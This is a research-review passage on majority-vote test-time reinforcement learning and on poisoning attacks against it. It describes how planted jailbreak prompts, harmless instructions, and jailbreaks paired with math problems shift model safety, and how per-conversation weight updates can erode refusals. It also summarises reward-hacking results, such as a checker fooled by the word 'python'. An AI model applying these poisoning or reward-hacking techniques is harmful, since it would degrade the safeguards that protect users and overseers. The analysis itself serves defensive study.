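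Training also gives weak majorities almost as much influence as strong ones. The usual method subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the answers match the pseudo-label, each of them therefore gets a weight of

$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this weight is largest when agreement is weakest. In the example with 10 matching answers out of 64, each matching answer gets a weight of 2.3, but if 48 had matched, each would get 0.58. The total is 23 for the weak majority and 28 for the strong one, a small difference given how much less reliable the weak majority is likely to be. If all 64 answers match, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

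### An unlucky sample or a wrong habit

A majority vote can produce a wrong label either because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because that answer is right but the sample happens to favour another one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors mathematically for questions with two possible answers.

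Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and $m$ an odd number of independent votes. The probability that the sample's majority differs from the model's most likely answer is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right).$$

This shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. More votes make the label more accurate if $\rho$ is above one half, because the most likely answer is then correct, but they make a wrong label more likely if $\rho$ is below one half, because the most likely answer is then wrong.

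The formula gives only an upper limit on how often the label is wrong, and this limit is loose for close votes. With 63 votes and $\rho = 0.55$, the limit is 73%, but the true probability is about 21%. That figure and those in the table are calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Chance that one answer is correct ($\rho$) | Label wrong, 1 vote | Label wrong, 63 votes | Label wrong, 255 votes |
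|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.04% | Almost never |
| 0.55 | 45% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 55% | 79% | 95% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 99.96% | Almost always |

A small change in how often the model answers correctly can therefore reverse the reward. When $\rho$ falls from 0.55 to 0.45, only about six answers in 63 change, but the label goes from usually right to usually wrong. With two possible answers, a wrong label rewards every incorrect answer and no correct one. Anyone who can plant prompts in the training data has a reason to look for questions where $\rho$ is near 0.5.

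Most questions have more than two possible answers, so a correct answer can win with far fewer than half the votes. The tipping point is then a tie between the two leading answers. If they have 10 and 9 votes out of 64, changing two votes can reverse their order.

In a test on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 votes, Wang and colleagues found that more votes gave steadier labels and steadier improvement, as the formula predicts. But the operator cannot tell from the votes alone which error is present. If 60 of 63 answers agree, that answer is almost certainly the one the model gives most often, but it may still be wrong. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the model.

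### How many wrong labels training can absorb

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They replaced some of the known answers to training questions with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which is the kind of mistake a majority vote makes. They tried seven combinations of model and subject, mostly with 2,048 training questions.

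Having up to 30% of the labels wrong did little harm in most combinations of model and subject. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when as many as 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models got worse in both subjects once half the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and lines), which are rare in the text that models learn from. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising answers instead of learning to reason.

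These limits may be too optimistic for a live service. Rahman and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts, but not every time. Real users also ask questions that the model never gets right. Some of the "wrong" labels in experiments like this may also be correct. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that 16.4% of the labels they had built from a model's wrong answers were right, because the official answer was incomplete or the checking program had not recognised an equivalent form.

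Zhu and Kang also found less tolerance for wrong labels of this kind, which lowered accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all were.

### Random and systematic errors

Training tolerates random errors much better than errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a faulty checker rewards a wrong answer with probability $a$ and fails to reward a correct one with probability $b$. A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the advantage of being correct is

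$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

If the errors are random and $J$ is positive, correct answers still earn more on average, and the noise mainly slows learning. If $J$ is zero, the reward contains no information about which answers are correct, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more on average.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when no rewards were flipped. With half the rewards flipped, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning, so the effect of the noise also depends on the model.

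An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer. Egashira and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi also review, trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted answers containing the word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit the error.

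The errors of a majority vote are systematic, so the same question tends to produce the same wrong label each time. A model can also always earn the full reward by repeating one answer, whether or not it is correct. This strategy would not have worked in Rahman and colleagues' experiment with altered labels, because those labels were fixed in advance instead of being set by the model's votes. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many wrong labels majority-vote training can tolerate.

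### Improvement from meaningless rewards

Some models improve even when $J$ is zero. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations. One is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability, may favour what the model already does often. Qwen often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.

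Another explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems during its original training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark that neither could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the results, found similar gains in models other than Qwen, and attributed them to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

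This uncertainty affects the main results for test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues' largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and some of those gains might have appeared whatever the pseudo-labels were. The problem is widespread, as 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Testing poisoning on the same models and benchmarks could make an attack look less harmful than it would be elsewhere, because improvement from other causes would hide some of the damage.

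### Collapse over long training

Majority-vote training often helps at first and then fails. Rahman and colleagues found that only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics benefited reliably. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved at science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates as it settled on a single answer to each question.

Wang and colleagues recorded a similar failure in a smaller Qwen model on AIME 2025. Almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of answers agreeing with the majority rose towards 100%, but the labels stayed wrong and accuracy fell to zero. Because the reward measures agreement, an operator who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

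Whether training collapses seems to depend on the amount of data. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that small datasets prevent collapse, and that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. On datasets of the size used for ordinary training, every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 updates while the reward kept rising. The traffic of a service that learns continuously is probably more like these large datasets than like a benchmark of 30 problems.

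Training can also damage a model without a visible collapse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models, 21.6% of problems that the model could initially solve ended with lower accuracy, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average accuracy still held steady or rose, because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

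The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did worst, losing accuracy on 54% of MATH-500 problems. Among the problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training but almost never by the final third. Once a wrong answer had become the usual winner, the correct answer rarely regained its lead. The strongest model, Qwen3-4B, lost accuracy on less than 1% of MATH-500 problems because it already solved most of them reliably.

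The size of these losses depends on how researchers count them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama model retained about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial majority vote had solved. Wang and colleagues count a problem as lost only if the model can no longer solve it, while Lin and colleagues also count a drop in how often the model solves it.

### Repairs that use only the model's answers

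Several groups have tried to make majority voting safer without adding outside information. Their changes can reduce the harm from unlucky samples and weak majorities, but have little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues' method addresses only unlucky samples. It trains the model on pairs of answers, only one of which matches the pseudo-label. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the same order as the pseudo-label, which makes the update smaller. The method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Some differences were large. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, ordinary majority-vote training cut one small Qwen model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while the new method raised it to 45.3%.

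It did not prevent the collapse on AIME 2025, where the model's most likely answers were wrong. The method also stores answers that all the samples agreed on, and trains on them again if the majority later changes. This helps the model retain what it has learned, but it would equally preserve a wrong answer that all the samples agreed on.

Selective labelling skips doubtful votes. In Yan and colleagues' version, the most frequent answer earns a reward only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. The method also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. An answer is uncertain if the model spread its probability over many possible next words while writing it.

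In the earlier example with $\rho = 0.45$ and 63 votes, this rule would leave the question unlabelled about 55% of the time. The chance of rewarding the wrong answer would fall from 79% to about 41%, and the chance of rewarding the correct one from 21% to about 4%. The model would learn fewer errors from such a question, but about nine in ten of the labels it received would be wrong. If $\rho$ were 0.30, the wrong answer would pass the test almost every time.

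Selective labelling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from 41.6% to 49.3% when each vote used 32 answers. More than two-thirds of the gain came from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Ordinary majority-vote training peaked at 14.5% on Minerva and then deteriorated, while selective labelling reached 41.6%. On a smaller general model, the average gain was 1.6 points.

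Other repairs try to preserve some reward for minority answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) bases each answer's reward on its share of the votes and the model's certainty while writing it. The method adds a bonus for less common answers if the model was certain about them, and drops very rare ones. In the paper's illustration, a wrong answer appears seven times and a correct one four times. Majority voting gives the correct answer no reward, while this method gives it 0.24 before the bonus.

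The method beat ordinary majority-vote training by an average of 2.6 points on one model and 2.0 on another. It can overturn a wrong majority, but only if the model is more certain when it writes the correct answer. A rare wrong answer written with equal certainty would get the same bonus.

Lin and colleagues instead track how often the majority answer to each question switches from one update to the next. While it is switching often, their method reduces the reward and gives a small one to strong minority answers. If a contested question then settles on one answer, the method skips many later updates on that question. On Llama-3.2-3B, the method cut the share of problems that got worse from 60% to 28%. It can slow a wrong answer's takeover, but it cannot detect whether the answer that finally wins is correct.

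### Repairs that check the answer

Correcting a confident mistake requires evidence from outside the vote. Liao and colleagues have a second model turn each solution into a short Python program, run it, and compare the result with the solution's final answer. In their main experiment, each answer that passes this check counts as five votes, and each of the others counts as one.

Suppose 30 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number and 20 are correct. If 3 of the 30 and 10 of the 20 pass the check, and each answer that passes counts as five votes, the wrong number gets 27 + 15 = 42 votes and the correct one gets 10 + 50 = 60. The correct answer wins even though only half of the solutions that reached it passed the check.

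Only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed the check were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. Weighted voting still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Discarding every answer that failed the check worked less well because it also removed correct answers.

The result was clearer on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. A standard solver can check these puzzles exactly. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52% to 49%, while training with the solver raised it to 79%.

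The table compares the repairs on AIME problems. The models differ, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Repair | Model and test | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, repaired | Can it help when the model's most likely answer is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller updates after close votes (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 19.1% | 23.5% | No |
| Selective labelling (Yan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.8% | 26.9% | Only by skipping weak majorities |
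| Rewards for minority answers (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 19.8% | Sometimes, if the model is certain of the correct answer |
| Tracking changes of majority (Lin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 15.6% | 24.1% | It slows the damage |
| Tool verification (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% | Yes, if a program can check the answer |

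Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of four or five points means solving one or two more. It is clearer that these repairs help than how much they help.

A check on the majority's answer works only if it doesn't repeat the majority's mistakes. *TRUER* (2026) warns that some methods train the checking model on the majority's own answers, so it can learn the same errors. Formal proof avoids this problem more convincingly. Chen and colleagues rewarded a majority answer only if a program could verify a proof of it. Across nine benchmarks, this did almost as well as training on the true answers. One model averaged 35.40% with the proof requirement and 35.56% with the true answers. But the proof applies to a formal version of the question, so a mistake in translating the question can still let a wrong answer through.

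Operators can also pay people to answer some of the questions. Another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review found that correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B learned far more from majority votes if they first trained it further on mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions. Both approaches need trusted data, which majority voting was meant to make unnecessary.

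## Planted prompts in majority-vote training

An attacker can poison majority-vote training, without casting any votes, by supplying questions whose most frequent answer will teach the model something harmful. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by adding prompts to the questions that five small models were training on. Adding harmful requests mostly made the models refuse more often. Adding either harmless requests or prompts that combined a harmful request with a mathematics question made them more willing to help with harmful requests.

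### Fifty prompts among 83 problems

The five models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and three from Meta's Llama family, had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. All were versions that follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The legitimate questions were the AMC competition problems that Zuo and colleagues had used. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes this set as 83 problems from 2022 and 2023, rewritten so that each answer is a whole number. Khattar and colleagues usually added 50 poisoned prompts, or 38% of the total.

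The harmful prompts came from three public collections of jailbreaks. Two, JailbreakV-28k and WildJailbreak, are general. The third, which the researchers call Llama artifacts, consists of prompts tuned to break the 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama model in the study. After planting some prompts from a collection, the researchers tested the model on other prompts from the same collection. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled each response as harmful or not, and the attack success rate is the percentage classified as harmful.

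Training followed the usual method, with 64 votes per prompt and eight prompts per update. Training on mathematics alone lasted 250 updates. To measure the effect of planted prompts on mathematics, Khattar and colleagues extended training to 350 updates so that the model would still get about as much practice on the real problems.

Training on mathematics alone barely affected safety. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak collection, the attack success rate changed by at most six percentage points. The exception was the 3B Llama model on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* similarly reports that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks maintained or improved safety on five benchmarks, though its rewards came from checking the model's answers instead of from votes.

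Small changes in these rates mean little. The untrained 1B Llama model answered 20% of WildJailbreak prompts harmfully in the mathematics experiment and 6% in the next one, perhaps because the test prompts differed.

### Harmful requests that increased refusals

When the stream contained harmful requests, the attack success rate fell in 13 of the 15 combinations and rose in one. The table shows the rates before and after training.

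| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the model's most common response to the planted prompts. Most of the models already refused most of the requests, so refusal was the majority response and became more common. The 1.5B Qwen model complied with most of the Llama artifacts, and compliance became more common in that case.

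A proof in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* supports this account. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer, and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If a round of training continued until it reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

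With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 19% would rise to 39%, 63%, 82% and 93% over four rounds, as long as it kept winning the vote. Each real update moves the model only part of that distance. Khattar and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so nothing in the reward limited how far the model could move.

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a different reward. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 unlabelled prompts, and rewarded each response according to how certain the model was while writing it. All four models were more certain when refusing jailbreaks than when complying. Before training, the models resisted between 83% and 96% of jailbreak attempts, and afterwards they all resisted at least 98.7%. Reversing the reward on the 8B Llama model lowered its rate from 84% to 72%, and random rewards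 hardly changed it, so the increase did not come from training alone.

But two results in the table do not fit the idea that the majority behaviour always grows. The 0.5B Qwen model answered 74% of the Llama artifacts harmfully before training and none afterwards. The 3B Llama model became safer on WildJailbreak, but training on mathematics alone made it safer still, so the planted prompts probably did not cause the improvement.

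### Why a refusal can win with few votes

The 0.5B model's reversal may come from how Khattar and colleagues' program counted votes. A response to a harmful request has no final number to compare, so the program used the last token of each response instead.

Refusals tend to end with the same few stock phrases, so their last tokens often match. Two harmful responses to one request usually end differently, even if they give much the same information. Suppose 44 of 64 responses are harmful and 20 are refusals. If 12 of the refusals share an ending and no harmful ending appears more than five times, the shared refusal ending wins the vote and only those 12 responses receive a reward. Under the usual weighting, which favours weak majorities, each of the 12 gets a weight of about 2.1.

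Khattar and colleagues give this as the reason refusals grew so much more than harmful answers did. It also means the result depends on how the software groups responses. A program that grouped them by meaning would count the 44 harmful responses together, and training could then make the model more harmful.

In preliminary tests, the researchers tried another rule, which gave the same blank label to every response without a number. This increased refusals even more on the 1.5B Qwen model, though not consistently across models and jailbreaks. Harmful responses without numbers should get the same blank label as refusals. Perhaps many harmful responses contained quantities or numbered steps, which would have separated them from the refusals, but the researchers left this question for later work.

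### The loss of mathematical accuracy

The planted requests also reduced the models' gains from the mathematics problems by 1.5 to 14 percentage points, which Khattar and colleagues call a "reasoning tax". The table shows each model's accuracy on the AMC problems. The last three columns give the results when harmful prompts made up 38% of the stream.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts |
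|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The Qwen models always finished more accurate than they started, so the attack removed only part of their improvement. The Llama models finished below their starting accuracy in eight of nine cases, though sometimes by a fraction of a point.

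A possible reason, based on the training logs, is that the models began to use the same phrases for different problems as they became more repetitive. The 8B Llama model opened many solutions with nearly the same words, and the 1B model often gave 0 as its answer. An accuracy of 1.2% corresponds to one correct answer in 83 problems, which is about what a model would score if it gave every problem the same answer and was right once.

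The smaller losses are less certain, since a loss of 1.5 points is little more than one problem. The longer training also didn't quite make up for the mathematics problems displaced by the planted prompts. With eight prompts per update, 350 updates on the mixed stream include about 1,750 attempts at mathematics problems, compared with 2,000 in the original 250 updates. Matching that would have taken 400 updates.

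Results also differ between versions of the study. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) published a shorter workshop paper under the same title in January, covering only the 1.5B Qwen and 8B Llama models. It reports that the 8B model's accuracy after training with JailbreakV-28k prompts was 2.1%, compared with 9.0% in the later paper. Accuracy after training on mathematics alone was 10.8%, while the later paper gives 14.0% in one table and 11.0% in another. Both versions report the drop to zero with the Llama artifacts. This 8B model was also unusually weak at the task. Zuo and colleagues started with a slightly newer 8B Llama model that solved 23.3% of the AMC problems, and majority-vote training raised this to 32.3%.

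A model can learn to refuse more without losing its mathematical ability. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on AMC stayed the same for one model and rose for the other three. But they did not mix mathematics into the training data, and they penalised the model for moving away from its original version. With a very weak penalty, the model resisted 99.7% of jailbreaks but lost 5.6 points on a general reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one. Long training also made one model refuse some harmless questions.

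### Harmless prompts that increased harmful answers

Khattar and colleagues then replaced the 50 jailbreaks with 50 ordinary requests from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k rose on all five models. It rose from 4% to 20% on the 3B Llama model, from 9% to 22% on the 1B, and from 27% to 38% on the smaller Qwen model. The increases on the 1.5B Qwen and 8B Llama models were three and two points, which may be noise. Mathematics accuracy was 0.4 to 14.6 points lower than after training on mathematics alone.

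Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. Almost any answer to a harmless request complies with it, so training rewards compliance whichever answer wins the vote. But a solution to a mathematics problem also complies with a request, and training on mathematics alone did not have this effect. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, training on harmless requests alone did not have it either. The effect may therefore depend on the type of request or the training method.

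If the result holds up, it is more worrying for an operator than the jailbreak result. Screening for harmful content would not remove these prompts, and honest users send similar ones all the time, so the same effect might occur without an attacker.

### Combining a harmful request with a mathematics question

To attack the model deliberately, Khattar and colleagues put a jailbreak and an AMC problem in the same prompt and told the model to answer both. Harmful responses all end differently, which is a problem for the attacker. The mathematics problem solves this by giving the program a number to extract.

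Suppose that 50 of 64 responses answer both the harmful request and the numerical problem, and 25 of those reach the same number. The other 14 refuse both and contain no number. The shared number wins the vote, and all 25 rewarded responses include harmful text. The reward depends only on the number, but the update makes the whole response more likely, including the harmful part. A response that refused the harmful request and solved the problem could earn the same reward, so the attack relies on the model usually answering both.

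On the 8B Llama model, training on these prompts raised the attack success rate for JailbreakV-28k from about 1% to 45% and cut mathematics accuracy to 3.3%, roughly half its level before any training. In Khattar and colleagues' workshop paper, the attack success rate on the 1.5B Qwen model rose from 23% to nearly 35%. The model's mathematics accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 37.7% after ordinary training.

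The researchers built the combined prompts for attacking the 8B model from the Llama artifacts, jailbreaks that already worked on it about 90% of the time. An attacker with such a jailbreak can get harmful answers without poisoning anything. The poisoning made the model vulnerable to a different set of jailbreaks that had almost always failed before.

These are the study's most alarming results, but they come from its least realistic condition. The combined prompts seem to have made up the entire training stream, so the poison share was probably 100%.

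The attack's success also depended on the choice of jailbreaks. In a test reported in an appendix, Khattar and colleagues built the 8B model's combined prompts from JailbreakV-28k instead. Harmful answers increased for about 100 updates and then returned to their original level. On the 1.5B Qwen model, combined prompts built from the Llama artifacts did not increase harmful answers to JailbreakV-28k, even though the model had complied with about 80% of the artifacts before training. Mathematics accuracy did not improve in either test. Amplification of the majority behaviour doesn't explain why the attack spread to other jailbreaks in one case and not in another.

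### A filter that accepts only numbers

Every AMC answer is a number, so as a defence Khattar and colleagues tried giving zero reward to all responses to a prompt if the winning answer was not a number. The model therefore learned nothing from such prompts.

The filter worked against ordinary jailbreaks on the 0.5B Qwen model, the only model for which the paper shows this test. Refusals didn't increase, and mathematics accuracy no longer fell. The filter failed against the combined prompts on both Qwen models, because the winning answer to those prompts is a number.

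The filter should also block most of the harmless instructions, although Khattar and colleagues do not report testing this. A general assistant that used this filter would lose most of its training data, because few of its users' questions have numeric answers.

### How much would carry over to a real service

Few attackers could supply 38% of a popular service's traffic. The training set was also so small that the model would have seen each planted prompt about 21 times in a run of 350 updates, whereas a service that trains on fresh traffic might use each message once.

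Khattar and colleagues varied the number of jailbreaks from 5% to 60% of the number of mathematics problems, or roughly 4 to 50 prompts. With the blank-label rule, the 1.5B Qwen model refused more as the number of jailbreaks rose. They do not report similar tests at lower shares for the harmless or combined prompts, the ones that made models more harmful.

A penalty for moving away from the original model might have reduced the damage, but *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that tuning such penalties could only delay collapse in ordinary majority-vote training. The same paper found that small training sets, of 128 or fewer mathematics problems, prevented collapse. Khattar and colleagues' mixed stream was only slightly larger, at about 133 prompts, yet several of their models lost most of their mathematical ability. A small training set may therefore be safe only when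 the operator controls what goes into it.

The safety scores are harder to interpret for models that have become repetitive. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that standard judges could overstate attack success by up to 13 points when training had made a model's output degenerate. A judge may also make the opposite error and call a model safe because it answers everything with a harmless stock phrase, even though it has not learned to refuse. This could partly explain the 1B Llama model's low attack success rates, since it had also almost stopped solving mathematics problems.

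There seems to be no published replication with lower poison shares or larger models. Antonelli and colleagues and *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) both cite the study, but they examine models that learn directly from text instead of from votes. Antonelli and colleagues' results give some reason to expect larger models to be more resistant. They briefly trained models on each harmful request before asking for an answer, and measured the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. This share rose from zero to as much as 16% for Qwen3 8B, but never rose above its initial 2% for Qwen3 32B.

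Larger models can still produce bad training data when someone else controls the text they read. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), six models with up to 32 billion parameters wrote answers about documents for use in later training. The models often followed instructions planted in the documents, and the distorted answers went into the training data.

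## Chat services that update weights during a conversation

A model can also learn without votes or ratings, by training to predict the words in a user's message. A chat service could do this after every message, keep the changes in an adapter that belongs to one conversation, and delete the adapter when the conversation ends. An attacker would write every example their adapter learns from, so the poison share is 100%. But the adapter affects only the attacker's conversation, so the result resembles a jailbreak unless the service also uses the learned changes for other people.

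Chat services that update weights during a conversation are still mostly a research idea. Antonelli and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no company offered a dedicated interface for test-time training.

### Learning to predict the user's message

A common version of the method comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*. The model reads a message of $n$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss is

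$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the real next token a probability of about one in 20, since $e^3 \approx 20$. The service then adjusts the adapter to lower the loss. Messages with a higher loss have more influence, and the service can skip those the model already predicts well.

It isn't obvious that predicting a question better should improve the answer. Hu and colleagues argue that a small training step of size $\eta$ on a question $x$ changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ by about

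$$\eta\,\nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

The product is positive if the weight changes that make the question more probable also make the answer more probable. It was zero or positive in 98.75% of 400 batches of specialist questions with their correct answers.

The same reasoning could apply to a harmful request and an answer that complies with it. But a refusal is also a natural reply to a harmful request, and the formula alone doesn't show whether compliance or refusal would gain more.

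On Llama 3 8B, the method raised scores for overlap with reference answers by 31% to 88% in four specialist subjects. When the model had to answer questions while it was still learning, three of the four gains shrank to between 5% and 14%. In these tests, a single adapter learned from thousands of questions, far more than one conversation would supply.

### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli and colleagues studied the most cautious arrangement, in which the service trains on the material for one request, answers it, and then restores the original weights. Averaged across models, the share of harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts rose from 4% to 17% when the model first trained on the request alone. The effect was inconsistent. On Qwen3 8B, most of the increase disappeared when training lasted more than one step.

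The attack became much stronger when the attacker could also supply examples of how a compliant answer begins. The average rose to 95%, and the larger models lost most of their resistance, with Llama 3 70B reaching 94% and Qwen3 32B reaching 78%. The attack also worked on a 120-billion-parameter model through a commercial fine-tuning service, where training on the request alone had no effect. Operators who allow this kind of learning should be especially careful about who writes the answers the model trains on.

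### Eleven updates before a harmful request

Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do more when the updates accumulate over a conversation. Their attacker can only send messages, and the service never trains on the model's replies.

The experiment used 100 conversations, each with 12 user messages, the last of which was a different harmful request. Four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters received each conversation twice, once with a weight update after every message except the final request and once with fixed weights. Another language model scored the final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. This judge agreed with human labels on 96% of 200 answers, and all eight of its errors were harmless answers that it counted as harmful.

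The table shows the attack success rate for a single answer and for the best of ten further attempts.

| Model | One answer, fixed weights | One answer, with updates | Best of ten, fixed weights | Best of ten, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

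On average, the updates raised the attack success rate by 13 percentage points for a single answer and 22 for the best of ten. With only 100 conversations, a ten-point difference on one model could be partly due to chance, but both measures rose on all four models. On the Qwen models, most of the successful attacks would have worked without the updates. The updates had the largest effect on the two models that had resisted the conversations best.

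Skipping messages that the model already predicted well did not help. With a loss threshold of 3, the service skipped at most 2% of the attack messages, and the attacks' success rates changed by no more than four points.

### Evidence that the weights were responsible

Feng and colleagues tested whether the training text mattered by keeping the conversations the same but training the adapter on something else. The table gives the average change in attack success across the four models, compared with fixed weights.

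| Text used for training | One answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own messages | +13.0 points | +22.3 points |
| Harmless messages on the same subject | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Harmful messages on a different subject | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| Harmless instructions on other subjects | −2.5 | −0.3 |

Results varied around these averages. Harmless messages on the same subject, for example, raised Llama's success rates by eight and ten points but lowered both of Gemma's by five. Still, neither harmful content nor a matching subject alone was enough to reproduce the full effect. Khattar and colleagues found a different result in majority-vote training, where harmless instructions made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

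A further test on Qwen3 8B measured the adapter's effect without the conversation. The researchers sent only the final request, with no earlier messages. The original model gave a harmful answer in 1% of attempts, and 5% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. With the adapter from the attack, these figures rose to 8% and 35%. Since neither model saw the earlier messages, the increase must have come from the weights.

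During a real attack, the updates also change the model's replies, which remain in the conversation and affect later answers. The researchers gave the original model, without the adapter, the conversations produced with updates. The attack's best-of-ten success rate was 80%, compared with 67% for conversations produced with fixed weights. An operator who detects an attack and resets only the adapter would therefore leave some of its effect in place, while ending the conversation removes both the updates and the altered replies.

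### What happens when the attacker hides the harmful content

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two existing jailbreak methods that avoid openly harmful wording in the messages used for training. Updates gave neither method a consistent advantage. Changes in best-of-ten success ranged from a 16-point fall to a four-point rise with one method, and no success rate changed by more than 2.5 points with the other.

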